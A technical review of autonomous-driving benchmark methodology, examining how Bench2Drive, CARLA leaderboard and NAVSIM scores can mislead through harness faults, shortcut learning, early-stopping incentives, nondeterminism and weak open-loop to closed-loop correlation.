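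*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes two ways of calculating the driving score, which treat slow driving differently. Under the CARLA protocol, each minimum-speed infraction multiplies the driving score by 0.70. Under the Bench2Drive protocol, slow driving affects only a separate efficiency metric, and the time limit is looser. If the car in the example had also driven too slowly once, it would score 29.4 under the CARLA protocol and 42 under the Bench2Drive protocol.

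The choice of protocol makes a considerable difference to published scores. Hydra-NeXt, an end-to-end policy, scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol. UniAD, another widely used policy, scores 37.72 and 45.81. A reader who compares two papers without checking the protocol could easily mistake this eight-point difference for the benefit of a new method. Most recent papers use the Bench2Drive version, so their driving scores do not directly penalise excessive caution.

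### An expert that saw too much

Recording human driving in a simulator takes a lot of work, so most CARLA policies learn by imitating a program, called the expert. The simulator gives the expert the exact position and speed of every road user. The policy in training, called the student, has to copy the expert's driving using only sensor data.

An expert's good driving can be impossible to learn from when it responds to things the student cannot see. Zimmerlin and colleagues used a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite, which slowed down for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. The student's cameras showed an apparently clear road, with no visible reason to brake. The researchers adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, once the pedestrian was in view. Students trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert's own record had not changed.

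*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem systematically and found three differences between expert and student. The expert could react to road users the student could not see. It knew other vehicles' speeds exactly, so it could safely pass through gaps that a student with rougher estimates should have avoided. It also knew the whole route, while the student received one target point at a time.

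To narrow the first two differences, they rewrote the expert, which they also named LEAD. The new expert ignores road users that the student's cameras could not see, including those hidden by darkness or bad weather, and considers only the traffic lights in the cameras' view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it does not predict a collision, and leaves more room when it turns across traffic.

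Addressing the remaining difference required changing the student. When its target point was in the next lane, the student tended to steer straight for it and ignore the traffic in between. Nguyen and colleagues fed the target point into the network earlier, together with the sensor data, and then supplied three points instead of one: the previous, the current and the next. They called the new policy TransFuser v6, since TransFuser++ is also known as v5.

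They measured the effect of each change on Bench2Drive and on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of about 2 km each. Every row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
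| More data, more sensors and a larger network | 62 | 95.2 |

The new expert raised the student's score by more than 11 points on the longer routes, with the same network and amount of data. The expert drove no better than PDM-Lite; both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. The student improved because it could now see what the expert was reacting to. On Bench2Drive the same change added only 1.4 points, and most of the rise to 95.2 came from better route information and scale.

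The one drawback of the changes was that the student left its route more often once it relied less on target points, which it had been using to find its way back after drifting off course.

### After TransFuser v6

Later papers show no clear advance on 95.2. In June 2026, AlignDrive ranked first with 89.07 on the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, which did not list TransFuser v6. In the same month, *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported a score of 77.90 for a policy that needs only front and back cameras. The policy takes 19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 528 for Hydra-NeXt.

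*Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a planning module that lets the user choose a target speed. The module raised the driving scores of two older policies, UniAD and VAD, by 28.5 and 32.7 points. It made TransFuser v6 follow the requested speed more closely but slightly lowered its driving score.

Older problems persist. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (November 2026) describes a policy that scored 65.51 and got stuck on 42 routes. On 26 of them, the part of the network that controls the brake kept the car still when the planned path required it to move. Seven years earlier, Codevilla and colleagues had seen cars stop and fail to start again.

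Bench2Drive's driving score leaves little room for further progress, because even PDM-Lite, with all its extra information, scores only 97.0. The success rate shows more clearly how much is left to improve. TransFuser v6 succeeds on 86.8% of the 220 routes, so it fails about 29. Each successful route scores 100, so the failed ones must average about 64 to produce its driving score of 95.2. That is slightly more than a car gets for completing a route but hitting one vehicle. *Comfortably Stuck*, by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, also reports faults in the harness itself.

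### The same policies on longer routes

Scores rose from under 10 on Leaderboard 2.0 in 2024 to 95 on Bench2Drive in 2025, but much of that rise came from the change of test. In one 2024 paper, TransFuser++ scored 5.6 on Leaderboard 2.0's secret long routes and 84.21 on Bench2Drive.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several policies on routes of different lengths. The longest were the validation routes in Town13, a large CARLA town that was not in the policies' training data.

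| Policy | Bench2Drive (150 m) | Longest6 v2 (2 km) | Town13 (12.39 km, new town) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 7 | not reported |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 22 | not reported |
| TransFuser v5 | 83.5 | 23 | 1.08 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 62 | 3.52 |
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 97.0 | 73 | 36.30 |

The ranking of policies changes with route length. HiP-AD beats SimLingo and TransFuser v5 on Bench2Drive's short routes, but on 2 km routes it scores less than a third as much as they do. Its developers trained it on data optimised for Bench2Drive, which may explain part of the difference.

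TransFuser v6's score falls from 95.2 to 3.52, but the two results are more compatible than they seem. A policy with an 86.8% chance of handling each scenario cleanly has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 100 independent scenarios without an infraction. It would commit about 13 infractions on a full route, and the version 2.0 formula multiplies all the penalties together.

Driving in an unfamiliar town also lowers the score. To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second version of TransFuser v6 on data that included Town13, and compared the two versions using a score that adjusts the infraction penalty for distance. The version trained on Town13 scored 14.65, and the other scored 4.04. Eight years after the first CARLA benchmark, an unfamiliar town still cut a leading policy's score by more than two thirds. Bench2Drive cannot detect this weakness because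 it has no unfamiliar towns.

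## Can a high score come from the test and not from the driving?

A driving score can mislead even about how a policy drives inside the simulator. *Comfortably Stuck*, an October 2026 audit of Bench2Drive by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, reports errors in the comfort metric and in how the test harness steers and navigates.

### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive reports comfort separately from the driving score. Its software splits each drive into one-second segments and checks six measures of motion, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and how fast the car is turning. A segment counts as comfortable only if all six stay within limits taken from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded human driving.

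Those limits are for data with ten measurements per second and angles in radians, but CARLA logs 20 per second and uses degrees. The software converted neither, so it doubled the measured jerk and overstated turning rates 57-fold. Moving cars therefore failed almost every segment, while a stationary car passed them all, and the software counted each additional second it stood still as comfortable.

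Across eight policies, comfort scores rose with time spent standing still (r = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation). UniAD and VAD stood still nearly half the time and had the two highest comfort scores but the two lowest driving scores.

Correcting the calculations reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car still passed. The researchers then divided each route into 100 equal lengths instead of seconds, so that a car scores nothing while it stands still. The correlation fell to 0.06. They acknowledge that they designed the new metric to have this effect, so the low figure does not prove that it measures comfort. They also compared the metric with speed, and found that policies that drove faster relative to the traffic tended to score as less comfortable (r = −0.69), but this is weak support for the metric because there were only eight policies.

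Policies with high driving scores had also seemed to drive harshly when measured with the old metric. With the new metric, the researchers found no link between driving score and harshness after accounting for differences in speed.

### A controller that steered for the policy

Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's planned path and another from the direction of the target point. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is tracking its path badly. The rule is supposed to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering more than half the time. The rule can hide a policy's drift by pulling the car back towards the route, and it can also weaken a swerve around an obstacle.

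Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this rule off and retested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the target point.

| Policy | Set-up | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without sensors | Default | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD | Default | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD | Own steering | 19.76 | 0% |
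| UniAD | Own steering, corrected target points | 26.06 | 10% |
| VAD | Default | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD | Own steering | 52.49 | 30% |
| VAD | Own steering, corrected target points | 59.32 | 30% |

On ten routes, one extra collision with a vehicle can change the average score by four points, which is about the gap between VAD and a program that cannot see. UniAD's drop of almost 34 points is much harder to explain by chance, and suggests that the controller had been doing much of its steering.

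The target points were also farther away in the test than in training. In the training data, the target point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car. During the test, the harness typically gave UniAD points 65 metres ahead and VAD points about 17 metres ahead. Both policies improved when the researchers brought these distances closer to those in training.

The steering experiment covered only ten routes and two policies. Of the eight policies, only those two used the default controller, so the fault does not explain TransFuser v6's high score. The researchers did not check whether the other six had trained with different target points.

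With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD scored 46.18 across all 220 routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues had listed scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD in 2024, so the corrected test reverses the ranking.

### Following the target point and copying the speed

A policy can learn to depend on target points even when the controller does not change the steering. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* compared two versions of TransFuser in 2023. The version given target points completed 84% of its routes on average, while the version given commands such as "turn right" completed 56%.

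The target points helped because they lie in the centre of the lane and the expert always drives through them. A policy that has drifted off course can get back by steering towards the nearest point, even if it has never learned to recover by looking at the road. A real car would need an accurate map to get the same help. Steering towards the next point also fails when that point is around a bend, because the car cuts the corner and may enter the opposite lane. CARLA warns entrants not to use the route points as their main means of navigation.

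Another shortcut is to copy the current speed. Recorded cars mostly continue at about the speed they are going, so a policy that receives its current speed as an input can predict its next speed well without using any information about the traffic. Such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The cars that stopped and never set off again in the NoCrash tests had a version of the same problem.

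KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a three-stage training recipe, py123d_garage, designed to prevent both shortcuts. The recipe withholds the speed and the target points until the network has learned to do without them. KE:SAI is a research group that includes several members of the TransFuser v6 team.

In pretraining, the network learns to recognise the road and other objects from camera images. In midtraining, the developers add a planner that receives the car's speed but no target points. At a fork, these inputs don't show which way the human driver intended to go, and a network that minimises its average error might aim between the two roads. The developers therefore use a diffusion model, a type of generative network that can learn both options and output one of them.

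Posttraining adds target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, while the image-processing part of the network stays fixed. The training software drops each point with 91% probability. All three are missing in about 75% of examples (0.91³), so the policy still has to drive using camera images. It also receives an image from one second earlier, which lets it estimate how other vehicles are moving without relying on its own speed.

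KE:SAI found that, for the same amount of computation, adding target points last worked better than providing them from the start. The resulting policy roughly matched the best comparable policies on six benchmarks without retraining for each one, and beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 on AlpaSim. Doing well on six different benchmarks makes it less likely that the policy's score comes from a quirk of one of them. Putting some target points off the road and counting how often the car followed them would test the target-point shortcut more directly.

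### When it pays to stop early

Leaderboard 2.0's multiplied penalties rewarded stopping early on long routes, and a short calculation gives the best place to stop. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. If the collisions are evenly spread, its score after x kilometres is approximately:

100 × (x/10) × 0.6ˣ

At first, the extra distance adds more than the collisions take away. The score peaks where its derivative is zero:

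1 + x × ln 0.6 = 0, so x ≈ 1.96

A car that stops at the best distance for its score gets about 7.2, while one that finishes the route gets 0.6. That distance depends on the collision rate, not the route's length, so stopping early would not raise this car's score on Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes.

Zimmerlin and colleagues made the same calculation for their own policy, TransFuser++. They estimated that its infractions cut the score to 43% of its previous value with every kilometre, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because this was only an estimate, they made the car stop after 1.5 km. On the long validation routes in Town13, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it drove no better and the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. From the low completion rates on the public leaderboard, they inferred that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not their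 developers had planned it.

They proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre rather than on their total number. The car in the example would then score 12 if it stopped at 2 km and 60 if it finished. CARLA adopted a different formula for version 2.1, which gives the same car 8.3 at 2 km and 12.5 at the end.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes version 2.1 as a strong incentive to finish the route, but in this example the incentive is fairly weak, since the last 5 km add only 1.4 points. Stopping early can also still raise the score if hazards are unevenly spread along the route. A car that has driven 9 km without an infraction scores 90 if it stops, but 58.8 if it finishes and hits a vehicle on the way. A team that knew which scenarios its policy would fail could therefore score higher by having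 the car stop just before them.

### When it pays to push through

The driving score can also favour a car that keeps going when it should stop. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars on either side of a road in CARLA and narrowed the gap from 3.64 metres to zero. They classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked. At those widths, SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run and had an average driving score of 52.2, while TransFuser v6 always stopped and averaged 39.1.

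Under the multiplied penalties, hitting a vehicle reduces the score by 40%, but a car that stops for good gets no credit for the rest of the route. However, a policy that keeps going can still score poorly. BridgeDrive, another learned policy, also never stopped, and once pushed a parked car 55 metres, but its average score was only 36.1.

Bulat and colleagues propose a metric called decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to passing cleanly when there is room and stopping when there is not. A car that always stops scores 0.50. In tests that also included left turns across oncoming traffic, TransFuser v6 scored 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although their driving scores were only about four points apart.

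### Different results from the same test

A policy can also get a better score by luck. Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario with the same policy and random seed, and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already identified collisions and heavy computer load as important causes of such differences in CARLA. Game engines run many calculations in parallel to save time, and do not always complete them in the same order. This can slightly change a car's position, which hardly matters in a game but can determine whether the car hits a pedestrian in a driving test.

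*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) ran TransFuser++ repeatedly on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. On 43.6% of them, about 96 routes, the test result changed between runs even though the policy and scenario stayed the same. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most often. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the result changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. But MetaDrive has no pedestrians, and the tests there had to use a different policy, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

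How much the driving varies between runs also depends on the policy. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* compares three runs of the same hard-braking scenario for each of two experts. The rule-based PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds every time, while the speeds of Think2Drive, which was trained with reinforcement learning, varied considerably.

Averaging over many short routes removes much of this variation. When Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies of each policy, the Bench2Drive scores in their step-by-step comparison had spreads of half a point or less. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, the spread was as large as 4.4 points. Using three target points instead of one raised the Longest6 v2 score by 1.4 points, but this could easily be chance, because the copies with one target point had a spread of 2.9.

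Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical entries on the public leaderboard differ by more than one point when the best scores were below seven. A team with 20 attempts a month could gain a point by submitting the same policy several times and publishing the best result.

### Tuning to the test

Bench2Drive's routes are public, and developers commonly use ten of them, called Dev10, to try out changes quickly. These ten are also in the final test. They make up less than 5% of it, but nothing prevents a team from also tuning its policy on the other 210.

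*Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs familiar CARLA scenarios with versions in which one factor is different, and reports widespread overfitting and shortcut learning in seven recent policies of this kind. According to Bulat and colleagues, the success rate dropped by an average of 22.8% on the changed versions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) attributes some failures like these to training scenarios with too few types of obstacle, and to experts that always follow the same path around them.

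Training a policy directly on a benchmark's score can make it worse at anything the score leaves out. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the PDM score, the main metric of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The original version of the score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The researchers made 42 pairs of nearly equivalent plans, with one plan in each pair travelling the wrong way, by an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores were practically identical.

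The problem also appears in trained policies. Reinforcement learning raised the PDM score of one version of a policy called ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but lowered its score for driving in the correct direction from 0.980 to 0.967. Another policy, NoRD, improved on both scores, so the drop is not inevitable. NAVSIM's newer metric includes direction, which the PDM score does not.

Secret routes make tuning harder, but they do not show how a team achieved its result. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for researchers and reviewers, reports that nobody could reproduce the top three results on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0. The code and models that the teams published performed much worse than their leaderboard entries.

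### Checks before trusting a score

A benchmark's developers can test it with a program that should fail. Bench2Drive already had one, AD-MLP, which uses no cameras and extrapolates the car's past movement. It scored 18.05 on the 220 routes and completed none without an infraction. This made the benchmark look sound, although AD-MLP could not show how much the target points helped. The constant-speed baseline tested that, because it received everything except the sensor data, and it scored 48.57 on Dev10. Any policy's score should come with the score of a baseline like this on the same routes.

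Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend that the controller never replace a policy's steering, and that target points be spaced as they were in training. For older results that used the default controller, they want researchers to publish both the original score and the score without the controller's help.

*Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* recommends evaluating each policy at least three times, and sometimes training three separate copies as well. Evaluating three copies three times each on Bench2Drive would take 1,980 runs, which helps explain why many papers still report only one evaluation. Zimmerlin and colleagues also recommend keeping Town13 out of the training data when it is used as the test.

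Researchers should publish the share of each route completed and the infractions per kilometre next to the driving score, so that readers can tell a car that stopped from one that crashed. They should also keep the full record of each drive. Anyone with those records can recalculate Bench2Drive's comfort scores without rerunning the simulator.

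## Can recorded driving replace a simulator?

Open-loop tests cost little, use real images, and give a deterministic policy the same score every time. But they can replace a simulator only if their scores predict how a policy will drive once it controls the car.

### Distance from the human driver

The traditional open-loop score is *displacement error*, the distance between a policy's planned positions and the positions the human driver reached at the same moments. Suppose a policy plans where the car will be in one, two and three seconds, and these points lie 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the recorded ones. Its average displacement error is 0.6 metres and its final displacement error is 1.1 metres. For policies that output steering instead of a path, researchers compare steering angles in the same way.

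Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether a network's steering error on recorded driving predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, varying the training data, network depth and training method, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They measured each network's squared steering error on recordings, then had the network steer in a simulated town and weather it had not seen. Among the better half of the networks, the absolute correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39.

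For example, two of the networks had similar steering errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake at a bend lasts a second or two, so it hardly affects the average error over hours of driving.

Better metrics raised the correlation somewhat, to 0.61 with absolute instead of squared error and to 0.65 when the researchers checked only whether the network steered left, right or straight on. The largest improvement came from adding test images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. With these images, the correlation reached 0.77 even with squared error.

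### Good scores without a camera

Despite these results, displacement error became the usual score for end-to-end policies on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings made for testing object detection. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of nuScenes scenes show simple straight driving. AD-MLP, the program that uses no camera images and completed none of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction, matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes. Most nuScenes policies also received a direction command derived from where the human driver ended up, so their input included information about the path they had to predict.

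A 2023 competition showed the same problem in a larger dataset, nuPlan, which has its own closed-loop simulator. Planners in nuPlan receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The competition tested how closely a planner predicted the human driver's path and how well it drove in the simulator. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that these two tasks were "fundamentally misaligned". Their best open-loop results came from a planner that received no information about its surroundings except the centreline of its lane. The centreline is enough to predict most human driving because people usually stay in their lane, but a planner with no information about other vehicles cannot brake for them.

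*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based planner that did well in closed loop. It selects a centreline, forecasts the traffic, generates several possible plans, simulates and scores each one, and drives the best. The team behind it won the competition with a hybrid that added a learned component for predicting the human driver's path.

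### How small errors grow

In the earlier kerb example, the policy made the same small error every second, but real errors can also become more frequent. A small mistake moves the car to a position that a competent driver would rarely reach, so the camera view becomes slightly unfamiliar and the policy is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

A short calculation shows how bad it can get. Let ε be the chance of a wrong decision at any step while the car is still on the expert's path, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most:

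ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T, as does εT², a general bound for imitation learning that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010. The table shows the calculation for a policy that makes ten decisions per second and gets one in 1,000 wrong.

| Length of drive | Steps | Error rate in an open-loop test | Expected wrong steps if the policy recovers at once | Upper limit if it never recovers |
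|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 40 seconds | 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 80 |

A drive ten times as long can have about 100 times as many wrong steps, even though the open-loop error rate stays at 0.1%.

Real policies fall between the last two columns, depending on how well they recover. This helps explain why the side cameras improved the correlation so much in 2018. Their images resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way, so the test began to measure recovery.

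Training can address the problem directly through DAgger, a method Yang and colleagues describe. The policy drives, a teacher labels the resulting situations with the right actions, and the policy trains on those labels.

### NAVSIM: four seconds from a real image

NAVSIM keeps the real images but replaces displacement error with the kind of checks used in simulators. The policy receives up to eight camera images, a lidar scan, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The command comes from the map, so it does not reveal where the human driver went. From this one moment, the policy plans the next four seconds of driving.

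The software then drives a virtual car along the plan in a simplified top-down view, using a controller and a basic model of how cars move. It updates the car's position ten times a second and replays the recorded movements of the other road users. The policy gets no new images and cannot revise its plan, so the software doesn't have to render anything.

The PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed, which uses the same kind of formula to choose among its own plans:

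PDM score = collision check × road-area check × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Collision check | 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 with a fixed object, otherwise 1 |
| Road-area check | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Progress | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover, up to 1 |
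| Time to collision | 0 if the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and direction, otherwise 1 |
| Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

A plan that passes every check but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. A plan scores 0 if the car hits a cyclist and is at fault. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes.

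The developers also filtered out the kind of easy scenes that had made nuScenes a poor test. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, and the human drivers scored 91%. The developers removed scenes in which this simple rule scored above 80%, as well as scenes in which the human scored below 80%, which was often due to faulty labels. The table shows percentage scores on the roughly 12,000 test scenes that remained.

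| Policy | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 20.6 |
| Network without cameras or lidar | 65.6 |
| UniAD (cameras) | 83.4 |
| TransFuser (cameras and lidar) | 84.0 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

A blind network was now about 18 points behind the policies with sensors.

To check the new PDM score against closed-loop driving, the developers ran 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator. For all five types of planner, the PDM score predicted closed-loop results better than nuPlan's displacement-based score did. The match was closer when they shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to four. However, the planners received exact positions instead of images, so the experiment did not cover errors in perception.

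In NAVSIM's four-second log replays, other road users also never react to the ego vehicle. If a road user runs into the ego vehicle from behind, NAVSIM usually does not count the collision as the ego vehicle's fault, so ignoring the traffic behind rarely lowers a policy's score. The original PDM score also leaves out compliance with traffic lights and stop signs.

NAVSIM no longer separates leading policies well. In a 2026 table by Yang and colleagues, 19 of 21 policies score within three points of each other, between 88.7 and 91.7. TransFuser's score varied by about one point when NAVSIM's developers trained it three times with different random seeds. One policy in the table, EvaDrive, scores 94.9, slightly above the human drivers, but it completes only 40% of routes on Bench2Drive without an infraction.

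### A second plan from off the path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which tests whether a policy can cope after leaving the human driver's path. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its two stages. In the first, the policy plans from a real recording, as before, and the software calculates where the plan would take the car. In the second, the policy plans again from several synthetic views of the scene around that point. Views closer to where the first plan ended are given more weight.

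The synthetic views come from *neural reconstruction*, in which software learns a 3D scene from real recordings and renders it from new positions. The developers generate these views in advance (*SV-WAM*, 2026), so the test still runs without a live simulator. The hard test set has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones (*SimScale*, 2025), or about 17 synthetic views for each real scene. It also uses reactive agents instead of log replay.

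NAVSIM v2 extends the score. Driving in the wrong direction or running a red light now reduces it in the same way as a collision, and the weighted average includes lane keeping and a second comfort measure. A policy loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. Without this exception, a policy could be penalized for crossing a lane line to pass a parked van, even though the human driver did the same.

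The hard set leaves much more room for improvement. In the table by Yang and colleagues, the policy EponaV2 scores 88.9 on the standard v2 test and 52.0 on the hard one. Even the two-stage test ends after the second plan, so it can reveal a policy that fails to steer back but not a fault that takes a minute to develop.

### Does NAVSIM predict Bench2Drive?

For *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, researchers at Bosch collected published scores for eight policies on both the original NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put the policies in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. They separately compared displacement error with the CARLA version of the driving score, using seven policies.

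| Open-loop metric | Policies | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Road-area check | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collision check | 8 | 0.45 |
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |

Lower displacement error is better, so if the metric were useful, its correlation with driving score would be close to −1. The reported correlation of −0.36 is too weak to distinguish from chance with seven policies, and recalculating it from the published scores gives about −0.14. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score.

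All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision check. With so little variation, the check's low correlation does not mean that collisions matter less than progress. The same applies to comfort, on which every policy scored at least 99.9. The product of the collision, road-area and progress scores predicted the ranking as well as the full PDM score did.

The clearest mismatch was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best collision score. The Bosch researchers argue that it drives too cautiously and is penalized for slowness, but their own data give this explanation little support. The eight-policy comparison used the Bench2Drive protocol, in which slow driving does not directly lower the driving score. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 also scored higher than SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, even though they made less progress on NAVSIM.

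The correlation of 0.90 is uncertain because it is based on only eight policies. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The table by Yang and colleagues lists both scores for three more policies, AutoVLA, DriveDPO and EvaDrive, and adding them lowers the correlation to 0.63. That figure is also uncertain, because the two scores for each added policy may come from different versions of it. The Bosch researchers excluded policies for that reason. Their eight policies also differ in network size, sensors and training data, and most of the Bench2Drive scores come from a single run, although repeated runs can differ by about five points.

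Even a perfect correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores would only show that two simulated tests rank policies alike. NAVSIM uses real images but moves the cars in software, and Bench2Drive simulates everything. Neither benchmark has a real car act on the policy's decisions.

### Why good plans fail when a policy drives

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the gap by running policies trained for open-loop benchmarks in closed loop. Their platform converts recorded scenes, including 421 from NAVSIM's hard set, to run in a common simulator. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average extended NAVSIM score along the way, calculated without its progress term.

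One cause is that the simulated images look different from those in training. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the recorded movements and changed only the images. The policies' displacement errors rose sharply. They then trained a separate network to make the policy's internal representation of the new images resemble those it had learned from, which removed much of the extra error.

The researchers consider the other cause, which they call objective mismatch, more important. Open-loop training teaches a policy to judge a four-second plan as if the car would follow all of it. In closed loop, the car typically follows the first half-second and then gets a new plan. The plan that looks best over four seconds may not have the best first half-second, and successive plans may contradict each other. Other drivers may also react to the car, which the policy never had to consider in training.

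Zhao and colleagues compared open-loop scores with closed-loop runs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation between them dropped quickly once the runs were longer than the four-second plan. This agrees with the calculation of compounding error and with NAVSIM's comparison, where shorter runs gave a better match.

Training a policy to score higher on an open-loop benchmark can lower its score on another test. DiffusionDriveV2 uses reinforcement learning to raise the open-loop score of an existing policy, DiffusionDrive. The new policy scored higher than the original on NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim's eight-second runs it scored 29.8, compared with 43.3 for the original.

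Zhao and colleagues also built a correction that works without retraining the policy. It converts the unfamiliar images, rescores the policy's candidate plans over the period they cover, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. The table shows its effect in the eight-second runs.

| Policy | Original BridgeSim score | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 67.8 |
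| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 61.5 |
| RAP | 52.1 | 80.9 |
| Human driver | 91.1 | not applicable |

The gains are large, but they do not prove that objective mismatch is the main cause. The correction assumes an accurate map and knowledge of the other vehicles' speeds and accelerations, which the original policies lack. It also chooses plans using nearly the same formula that BridgeSim uses to score them. One of RAP's two comfort scores fell from 93 to 46, so part of the improvement came from making the ride less comfortable.

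### Counting errors where the policy is unsure

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar returned to comparing a policy's output with a human's or an expert's, but weighted the errors differently. They reasoned that closed-loop failures tend to happen in rare or difficult situations, where the policy is uncertain. An ordinary average gives these situations no more weight than driving on an empty straight road.

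Uncertainty was measured by running the same network several times on the same input, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. The more the outputs varied, the more uncertain the decision. The metric multiplies each error by a power of this variation, then combines several kinds of error into a single number. Unlike NAVSIM, it requires no map or labels for other road users.

The researchers tested the metric on 82 versions of TransFuser, which drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, compared with at most 0.61 for earlier metrics, including the PDM score. The left-right-straight metric, which had a correlation of 0.65 in 2018, had one of only 0.22 on these harder routes. When the researchers measured uncertainty by comparing separately trained networks, the new metric's correlation rose to 0.80, but this takes much more computing.

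A correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation in driving scores. The correlation may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers optimised the weights that combine the different errors, and all 82 policies were variants of one design. When they also tried the approach on small physical vehicles, it did not beat plain error on every measure.

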